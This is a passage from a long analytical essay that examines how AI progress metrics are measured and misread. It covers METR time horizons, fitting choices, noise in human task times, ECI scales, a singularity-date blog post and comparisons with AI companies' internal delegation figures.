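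None of this tests a forecast for 2030. That would require fitting curves to old data and checking them four or five years later, and METR's series has only a handful of models from before 2023. There are also fewer independent six-month tests than there seem to be. The reasoning era had lasted 19 months when Epoch AI published, which is enough for three separate six-month periods, and adding models one at a time mostly tests the same periods again. Even a long run of accurate predictions wouldn't guarantee that a curve will keep holding. Von Foerster predicted a population singularity 66 years ahead, and population followed a hyperbola for about 40 of those years before departing from it.

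### A date from one series out of five

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from early 2026, predicts a date in 2034, specified to the millisecond, and includes a countdown. It doesn't mention using AI for the analysis. The author collected five data series: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test for language models), tokens per dollar, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot, and the number of papers on the preprint site arXiv about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

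The author explains that fitting one hyperbola to all the series doesn't work, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is nearly a straight line. If the data are roughly straight, the best-fitting singularity date is always the latest one the program is allowed to try. The author therefore tried many dates for each series separately, looking for one that fit better than the dates on either side. Only the count of papers had such a peak. Removing that series moves the date to the edge of the search range, while removing any of the other four changes nothing.

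The post says all this openly. It argues that human attention to AI is speeding up while the machines improve steadily, and that institutions will struggle to cope long before 2034. It does not conclude that machines will become superintelligent that year. Someone who shared only the countdown, which the author meant as a joke, would leave out the post's actual argument.

A reader later found three wrong MMLU scores. The author corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because MMLU was one of four series, out of five, that had no effect on it. The unchanged date is therefore not evidence that the result is robust. The millisecond precision is also uninformative, because a program will print as many digits as someone asks for. The post also gives a confidence interval, but it was calculated on the assumption that a hyperbola is the right curve and paper counts are the right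 series.

The claim that machines are improving at a constant rate is weaker than the post suggests. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code can't exceed 100%, so neither could follow a hyperbola for long, and Copilot has only two data points. The author sensibly took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, because the values span five orders of magnitude. But a straight line through logarithms represents exponential growth, so on that measure the "constant rate" means that the number of tokens a dollar buys multiplies by the same factor every year.

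## Uncertainty inside each data point

Each dot on METR's chart is a time horizon that METR estimates by fitting a separate statistical model to uncertain inputs. People who fit a curve to the chart usually treat these estimates as measurements. A quick analysis tends to start from a table with one horizon per AI model, so the uncertainty is already missing when the agent starts writing code.

### From test results to a horizon

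The S-shaped curve that METR fits to an AI model's results is a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates the other two quantities for each AI model by finding the values that make its successes and failures most likely. The first, $h$, is the 50% horizon, because the exponent is zero when $t = h$. The second, $\beta$, is the slope, which sets how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time gives

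$$H_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 2.1 hours with a slope of 0.8. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. In the original time-horizon paper, METR found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a slope of about 0.86.

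The slope also depends on which logarithm the analyst uses. A slope of 0.6 per natural-log unit equals 0.42 per doubling of task length. An agent that put 0.42 into the formula above would get an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 1.2 hours, and the error would be easy to miss because 26 minutes is a plausible result.

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't describe short and long tasks separately. As METR (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. A model's 80% horizon can therefore fall without the model becoming less reliable. Naam's comparison with company data used 80% horizons, so it depends on this weaker part of the fit.

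Someone who has only a model's average score on a benchmark can't estimate the slope, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns of possible large errors in that case. An analyst can still assume a slope. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), which doesn't mention using AI, set it to 0.7 for every model, calculated horizons from overall accuracy alone, and still got roughly exponential growth. A wrong slope seems to distort individual horizons more than the trend.

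### A penalty on the slope

The mistake that METR fixed on 3 March 2026 was in how it estimated $\beta$. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explained it later that month in a note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which doesn't mention AI use. The code looked for the most likely curve after subtracting a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$. This technique, called regularisation, can stop a model from fitting noise, but here it pulled every slope towards zero and made every curve too flat.

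A curve that is too flat makes the horizon too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so the data mainly fix the curve at lengths below its horizon, and a curve that falls too slowly from there reaches 50% too late. For a weak model, most of the data lie above the horizon, so the same flattening moves the 50% point to shorter tasks. Because recent models are strong, the correction lowered their 50% horizons, by up to 20%.

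Despite METR's careful checks, the mistake got into widely cited results. A quick analysis could easily repeat it, because the standard logistic regression in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, applies a penalty of this kind unless the user turns it off.

### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

Barry then looked for other choices that might change the results, concentrating on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so there were few results beyond 12 hours to fit the curve to. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, with an upper bound more than twice the length of the longest task.

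Because there is so little data on long tasks, results on very short tasks can move the horizon. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, the logistic curve predicts a failure rate of only 0.5% on one-minute tasks. AI models do occasionally fail such tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Barry demonstrated this by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because the others' horizons were further from the longest tasks in the set.

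Next, Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. One gave all AI models the same slope, two capped success at 99.5% to allow for careless errors, and four dropped the assumption of a fixed formula, for example by averaging success rates over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon.

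One of the curves came from Gus Hamilton, who is outside METR. He had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which researchers use to model survival, treating the AI's failure at a task as a death. Barry included this model and credited Hamilton. It predicted results about as well as METR's own curve, so it gave METR a credible alternative to test against.

To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. The version with one shared slope did best on both measures of error. Barry's later figures imply that this version gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours, 30% below METR's estimate. Its lower error doesn't prove that 8.4 hours is closer to the truth, because the test averages over all models and tasks, and few of them are near the long end.

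A model's estimated horizon depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also generally good at optimisation tasks like these. Barry therefore suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

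Estimates also rested on few tasks when horizons were shorter. shash42 counted only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests.

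shash42 also suspected that METR's link between task length and success depended on the very shortest tasks, those under a minute. In the comments, another user had Claude download METR's code and repeat the regression without them. The slope barely changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling of task length, though the share of variance explained fell from 0.83 to 0.51. shash42 accepted the correction. The commenter had at first posted slopes per natural-log unit instead of per doubling, and fixed this in a later edit. A METR researcher pointed out that the share of variance explained naturally falls when the tasks cover a narrower range of lengths. This was a useful AI-assisted check, and it was quick to correct because the code and data were public.

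### How long the tasks really take people

The formula treats $t$ as exact, but METR doesn't know precisely how long each task takes a typical professional. Where people completed the task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it uses an expert's estimate instead for 29% of the January 2026 tasks.

Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true time, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take three hours or twenty. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but most of the longest tasks have no successful human attempts.

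These errors bias the horizon estimates. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose times METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam are disproportionately people who had a lucky day. A model that solves them therefore seems to have a longer 50% horizon than it has. Mixing up easy and hard tasks also flattens the curve of success rate against task length, which lowers the estimated 80% horizon.

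Barry measured the effect in two ways. The first, treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The second, SIMEX, adds extra noise to the task times, measures how the horizon changes as the noise grows, and extends that relationship back to zero noise. With METR's usual curve, SIMEX lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. The table shows the results for several curves. The first column of figures is approximate because it is worked back from Barry's rounded percentages.

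| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, all tasks | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks only, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic with one shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

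The correction brings the four curves much closer together, so much of their disagreement may come from how each handles noisy task times. But SIMEX extrapolates to a noise level nobody has observed, and Barry warns against relying on these numbers. In the simulations that added as much noise as Barry thinks the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%.

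Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates inside METR's confidence intervals. That is true of most choices made one at a time. But when Barry applied the noise correction and used only private tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was right at the bottom of its interval, and slightly below it for two of the curves. Both changes are defensible, and an analyst could make both without trying to get a low number.

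The size of the errors is also uncertain. Barry assumed that they follow a log-normal distribution, in which very large errors are rare. In a July 2026 LessWrong comment that doesn't mention AI use, Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, reported that a distribution with more extreme errors fitted the human times in METR's public data clearly better. If Korenblit is right, a few tasks may have very wrong times, and a few tasks near the end of the task set are enough to change a horizon.

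The 80% horizon is even harder to estimate. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the Bayesian reanalysis in which coding agents chose the priors, Moss (2026) argued that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. Tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on an hour-long task of average difficulty, 95% on an easier one and 45% on a harder one. Its average success rate across the three is only 73%, so its 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task is shorter than an hour. For a randomly chosen task, Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

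A METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the curve already reflects much of this variation. Moss agreed that the post had described METR's method wrongly. Barry had also built a Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's model was treating errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The two models used largely the same data but gave 80% horizons more than ten times apart. The disagreement was partly about how to treat tasks that nobody had timed.

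Moss says that the choice of definition changes forecasts by no more than about a year. In Moss's own results for exponential growth, however, it moves the forecast date for month-long tasks at 80% success by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

Some analyses have no measured human times. For *WeirdML time horizons*, a LessWrong post, language models estimated how long every task would take a person, and the post says there is no ground truth to check the estimates against. An error shared across the estimates would be especially hard to notice, because asking the same language model again would probably reproduce it.

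METR's November 2026 set includes much longer tasks, so Barry's percentages don't carry over to today's leading models, though the underlying problem probably remains. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones, and Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to estimating difficulty and timing people.

### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

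METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, $f$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an AI system's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. All 26 AI systems share the same $f$ and $\beta$. In METR's version, $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that longer tasks never become easier on average. Their acknowledgments don't mention AI use.

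A second model is based on item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. It gives each of the 228 tasks its own difficulty, even when tasks are the same length. It also accounts for correlation between repeated runs of the same task, which makes them less informative than independent runs. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task should have been all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. An analysis that counts eight runs of one task as eight independent observations will therefore understate the uncertainty.

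In both models, $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes because tasks in that range are almost equally difficult. The 50% horizon is the length at which $\alpha = \beta f(\log_2 t)$. Where $f$ is flat, a small increase in ability lengthens the horizon a lot, and a small error in measuring ability causes a large error in the horizon. For example, a system with a 15-minute horizon is almost two doublings ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon on METR's chart, but their success rates differ only slightly at every task length.

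The new estimates differ most from METR's for the six AI systems with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the estimates are nearly the same. Both new statistical models also predicted success on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's formula with a shared slope, on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Much of the improvement came from those six systems.

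METR's horizons may still be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, and a better measure of that than of the length of task a system can do. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores, $\alpha$, into minutes, and the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), better than their own new horizons did. The flat region also makes it risky to assume that horizons beyond 30 hours will behave like those below. Longer tasks could include another flat stretch, where horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in ability, or a steep one, where they would stall.

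### Why the doubling time holds up better

In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, which used AI-written code, errors in human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% but affected the horizons much more. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

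Algebra explains most of the difference. Suppose METR's professionals were unusually slow, so that every task time is too long by the same factor $c$. METR's formula depends only on $\ln h - \ln t$, so multiplying every $t$ by $c$ gives the same fit with $h$ multiplied by $c$ as well. If the true horizon is $H_0 \cdot 2^{x/d}$ after $x$ months, where $d$ is the doubling time, the logarithm of the measured horizon is

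$$\log_2(cH) = \log_2 c + \log_2 H_0 + \frac{x}{d}.$$

The error shifts the whole line up or down, which changes when the line reaches a given horizon but leaves its slope at $1/d$. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the date by a little over four months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or by more than eight months if they double every seven.

ErnestScribbler also found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's times come only from people who succeeded, and those who gave up would presumably have needed longer. Barry's noise correction had the opposite effect, lowering Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third. An analyst who applied only one of these corrections could make a good case that METR's horizons are much too short or much too long.

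An error that grows with task length changes the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error without METR's unpublished data. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but become steadily less accurate as tasks get longer, so that METR records 8.5 hours for a task that would take a typical professional 17. The recorded horizon would then double only nine times while the true horizon doubles ten times, and a measured doubling time of 131 days would mean a true one of 118.

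Errors that affect only the newest models also change the slope, especially over short periods. Barry's noise correction for Opus 4.6 is 0.64 doublings, or about two and a half months of progress if horizons double every four months. That is about the time between Anthropic's releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 may need some correction too, which would offset part of the difference. But a sudden speed-up based on the last two data points may reflect the limits of METR's task set rather than a change in AI progress.

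## Graphs that look right and measures that mean something else

A graph can mislead because someone drew it wrongly or because its measure doesn't support the headline. Suppose a coding agent draws a bar chart of ECI scores and starts the vertical axis at 140. A model that scores 150 gets a bar twice as tall as one that scores 145, but the ratio means nothing because ECI has no true zero. Anyone who looks at the axis can spot this. Now suppose the agent plots METR's time horizons correctly, and someone posts the graph under the headline "AI can now do a week of anyone's job". Checking the dots won't reveal the problem, which is that the data cover software tasks that a program can grade, not jobs in general.

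That second problem is a failure of construct validity, meaning that the measure doesn't capture what people take it to measure. Validity depends on the claim as well as the measure, so the same horizons are still decent evidence that models are getting better at software tasks.

The explanation attached to a correct graph can also go beyond the data. In late November 2026, METR rearranged OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text into a plot that showed a jump around March. A reader who saw only the plot could easily take the jump as a sign that AI was speeding up research. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) called the main plot clickbait. gw prefers the explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. The opening of the comment doesn't mention AI use. gw claims only that METR should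 have considered this explanation, not that it is definitely right.

### Polish costs very little now

A clean layout and full citations used to suggest that someone had spent hours with the data. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (October 2026) disclosed that Opus 5.5 took minutes to do the research, graphs, layouts and citations for a post about AI progress, working from a couple of sentences of suggestions. Mollick then picked from many versions and gave feedback as vague as "make it better".

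The model also flagged that Mollick had miscounted the months between his two books, so a quick process can catch errors too. But readers can no longer infer from a graph's appearance that anyone checked its numbers. Choosing among many versions of a graph adds another forking path if the versions differ in data or axes as well as colours.

The astrophysicist Paul Sutter had a similar problem. In February 2026, he showed collaborators a new version of his program for finding the empty regions between galaxies. He had written it with a lot of help from AI, and it was ten times faster than the old one. According to Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, a collaborator interrupted ten minutes into the talk because something seemed off. The program handled the edges of the galaxy surveys wrongly, which made every later calculation wrong too. Noticing the error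 took someone who knew what the results should look like. Sutter disclosed the AI's role in a magazine article that August.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

METR's chart is easy to misread, even in METR's own version. Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's view that people often misinterpreted the original because its measures are complex. In January 2026, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors listed common misreadings in a note for METR.

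The horizon measured on software tasks does not apply to work in general. When METR used the same method in other domains, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with an eight-hour software horizon might therefore have a horizon of 5 to 12 minutes for clicking through a website. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some data, task length may not predict success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and a model's success rate.

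Another misreading is that people can hand over any task shorter than a model's horizon. A 50% horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time, and some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current methods. The note estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, while METR's January set had 228 tasks in total. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

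Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI automates. A model with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but each failure may take longer to sort out. To estimate a research speed-up from a horizon, an analyst would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its work.

The meaning of very long horizons is also unclear. Most months-long projects involve other people, but METR's tasks at the time were self-contained and involved no conversation with a person. The data therefore can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need a manager's regular feedback to do a three-year project.

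The gap between performance on METR's tasks and performance on real work may also grow over time. Developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so METR's tasks tend to resemble the ones used in training. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies train on, which is hard, according to the note.

The author still stands by the long-run trend, in which time horizons double every six or seven months, and by the forecast that AI would complete month-long software tasks in 2030 if that trend continued. The exact horizon of any one model mattered much less. METR then put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

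### The vertical axis changes the story

The same trend in AI progress can look steady on a chart of ECI scores and almost vertical on a chart of horizons in hours. Suppose a model has an ECI score of 150 and a two-hour horizon. If ECI rises by 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every four months, its successors will reach 164 points and 16 hours after one year, then 178 points and 128 hours after two. The ECI score rises by 14 points in both years, but the horizon grows by 14 hours in the first year and 112 in the second.

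This happens because both METR and Epoch AI estimate an ability score from test results. Epoch AI's ECI reports a version of that score directly. METR converts its score into the time a person would need for a task, and each fixed increase in the score multiplies that time by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian explain that leaving out the conversion lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

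Plotting the same horizons on a different scale has a similar effect. Before its March correction, METR estimated a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months later. On an axis marked in ordinary hours, that increase is bigger than all earlier gains combined. On a logarithmic axis, it is 1.4 doublings, compared with about 6.5 between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

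Neither axis shows the true amount of progress. Hours are a real unit, but a task that takes ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard. Whether ten ECI points represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale depends on the assumptions in Epoch AI's model. dprkay also suspects that ECI and AECI may be biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks to suit current models and companies train models with the benchmarks in mind.

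A claim that progress is "exponential" or "linear", or that it has sped up, therefore needs a unit. If the ECI slope becomes 1.9 times as steep, a seven-month doubling time shrinks to about 3.7 months. It would be accurate to say either that the pace of progress nearly doubled or that yearly growth nearly tripled.

### One model on two indices

Two indices of the same kind can seem to disagree. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) compared Claude Mythos's position on Epoch AI's index and on Anthropic's. Outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's it appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. Todd gave Anthropic's index more weight because these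 skills matter more for AI speeding up AI research. The post doesn't mention using AI for the analysis.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus instead cited a graph by Ramez Naam as evidence that Mythos wasn't far off trend on ECI, a broader measure. His discussion of the graph doesn't mention AI use either.

However, Epoch AI hadn't published a score for Mythos. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that Naam's graph used Anthropic's own scores, converted to Epoch AI's scale so that readers could compare Claude models with those of other companies. The "broader measure" was Anthropic's measure on a different scale. The difference was mostly that Mythos was now compared with the industry's trend instead of Anthropic's own. Anthropic's earlier models had been behind on ECI, so Mythos could be far above the company's trend while only catching up with the industry's.

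The conversion also used the wrong model as a reference point. According to a footnote in Todd's post, Anthropic fixed the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points instead of the June version, which made Anthropic's scores too high. By itself, giving 130 points to a better model would lower every score. But if Anthropic also kept GPT-5 at 150, the mistake would stretch the scale. For example, if the October model should have scored 132, the 18 points between it and GPT-5 would become 20, and a model that should score 160 would score 161.1. Every slope would look 11% steeper, but the ratio between two slopes would stay the same, so this error couldn't have produced METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times.

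### A horizon of 444 billion minutes

Some analysts try to fix the validity problem by changing the measure. METR's 50% threshold isn't based on how often people succeed, and people in METR's data also fail more often as tasks get longer. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing models with people directly. The post doesn't mention using AI, and in the comments the author says they don't trust ChatGPT to run one of the regressions without mistakes.

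METR had fitted an S-shaped curve to its human testers' success rates as well as to each AI's, and the author found the task length at which the two curves cross. The model is more reliable than the testers only on tasks shorter than that. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. This "human-intersection" horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period.

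Then METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5. In the analysis, Opus 4.5 had a human-intersection horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for the previous leading model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The curves' formula explains the jump. On a log-odds scale, each curve becomes a straight line with height $a$ at one minute and a downward slope of $b$ per doubling of task length. The lines cross at a length $t^*$ given by

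$$\log_2 t^* = \frac{a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{AI}} - b_{\text{human}}}.$$

The human slope was 0.38, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 0.58 and Opus 4.5's was 0.40. Opus 4.5's line was therefore almost parallel to the human one, and nearly parallel lines cross very far away. Small changes in either slope then move the crossing enormously. Working back from the published results, the top of the fraction is about 0.77 for Opus 4.5. Keeping that fixed gives:

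| Difference between the slopes | Task length at which the curves cross |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | About 740,000 years |
| 0.03 | About 100 years |
| 0.04 | About 14 months |
| 0.05 | About 30 days |
| 0.10 | About 3.5 hours |

No task in METR's set was longer than about a day, so the data aren't enough to distinguish a difference of 0.02 from one of 0.03 with any confidence. At the published crossing point, the fitted curves also predict only about five successes in a million attempts for both Claude and the human testers, so "more reliable than people" means very little there.

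The author warned against taking the 444 billion literally and tested how much it depended on the human data. METR had said that its testers weren't well motivated to finish long tasks, and the fitted curve put their success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. When the author assumed that better-motivated people would succeed on 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4, which reversed the order of the two models.

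The post fitted a hyperbola to the human-intersection horizons and forecast when AI would surpass people at every task length. The date was September 2026 with METR's testers, December 2026 if people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they succeed on 80%. When a commenter objected, the author replied that the forecast was much more stable than the horizon. The dates are indeed close together. Near a singularity, a curve's height can change enormously while the date of the singularity barely moves.

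But all three dates assume the same type of curve. The author also extended the trend in the models' slopes until it reached the human slope, which gave roughly 2029, with wide error bounds. Changing the method therefore moved the date by more than two years, several times as much as changing the human baseline did. The slope trend was noisy, and across all companies it became statistically significant only after the author added Opus 4.5.

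A smaller problem is the definition of a month. The post puts the success rate of METR's testers on one-month tasks at 3%. METR's fitted curve gives about 3% for tasks that take 30 full days (720 hours), but about 7% for tasks that take 167 working hours, which METR counts as a month. The post's forecasts for "1-month" tasks therefore probably refer to tasks about four times as long as METR's one-month tasks.

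Comparing AI with people is sensible, and the post makes a good case that a fixed 50% threshold isn't a human standard. But it measured performance against paid testers who often gave up on long tasks. The author accepts that matching them doesn't mean Claude is better than well-motivated engineers.

### Horizons from inside the companies

Naam's November comparison, whose opening doesn't mention AI use, approached the validity problem by looking at real work. Its ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare 80% horizons converted from ECI with the companies' internal figures.

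A second chart in the post converts the ECI score of the best model available on 1 September into a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 come from converting the scores of matching models instead of the best one, so the choice of model changes the ratio about fourfold. Naam also compared the internal figures with the AI 2027 scenario and got ratios of 111 and 114, but that comparison tests a forecast rather than a measurement.

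An analyst converts ECI into hours by fitting a line through models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, then using it to estimate horizons for models that have only the score. Naam takes the internal figures from the companies, citing Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

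The 80% horizon is also short when estimated without Naam's method. METR's type of curve can be drawn through the two success rates at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. Success falls only from 46% to 35% when the tasks double in length, so the curve is shallow and reaches 80% only at about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's newest 50% figure for leading models is around a working week, so a gap of roughly 18x remains.

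The two kinds of horizon share a unit but measure different things:

| | Horizon converted from ECI | OpenAI's internal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Resemble METR's fixed, self-contained set | Whatever researchers chose to delegate |
| Human time | Based on skilled professionals with little context | Based on estimates for research work at OpenAI |
| Success | Mostly a program's grade | Completing the task without anyone stepping in |

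METR noted in January that top engineers, such as AI companies' staff, would be faster than METR's testers. If OpenAI's researchers need a third of the time that METR's testers need for the same task, a task that counts as three hours in METR's data counts as one hour in OpenAI's. That would reduce the ratio from 33 to 11 without any difference in what the AI can do.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Including those tasks more than doubles the success rate compared with excluding them. Fortune also described the range as the time agents took, while The Rundown AI describes it as the time a person would need. An agent collecting data from news reports could easily put these two measures in the same column.

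Length may also poorly capture what makes these tasks hard. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A single horizon averages over this difference and changes whenever researchers delegate a different mix of tasks.

In an addendum to the post, Naam responds to critiques that ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. None of these alone seems able to explain the whole gap. If horizons double with every 4.7 ECI points, as in the example above, a score would have to be wrong by about 24 points to produce a 33-fold error, which is more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic's lead could help explain the figures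 of 133 and 177, which use the best model available, but not those of 33 and 41, which use matching models. Naam says the post uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

The point about impossible tasks is stronger. If 15% of delegated tasks can't succeed, perhaps because the researcher's idea was wrong, the success rates on the rest are 54% and 41%. The two-point calculation then gives an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes instead of 16. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80% on the full mix. If 15% are impossible and researchers work three times as fast as METR's testers, Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 5. The 15% and the threefold speed are both guesses, but they show how much of the gap could come from definitions.

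Some of the gap is probably real. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most work, and OpenAI's figures show agents often failing at tasks well below the horizons on METR's chart. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at an 80% success rate, because agents can do some days-long tasks without doing most of them reliably.

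Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends more on the 80% threshold. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. The same two-point calculation gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which looks like almost no progress. But the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 133, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months, so the gap still grew, but only by about half. The 80% horizon barely rose because the curve was shallower in October, even though success rates had risen sharply in both groups of tasks. OpenAI's researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of either trend may reflect better choices of task rather than better agents.

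## What different kinds of checking catch

Someone who says they checked an analysis may have rerun the code, looked up the numbers, or asked another AI model whether the result seemed right. Each of these checks catches some errors and misses others.

| Check | What the checker does | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Runs the same code on the same data | Results that don't come from the code, missing files | Wrong data, wrong methods, bugs that repeat every time |
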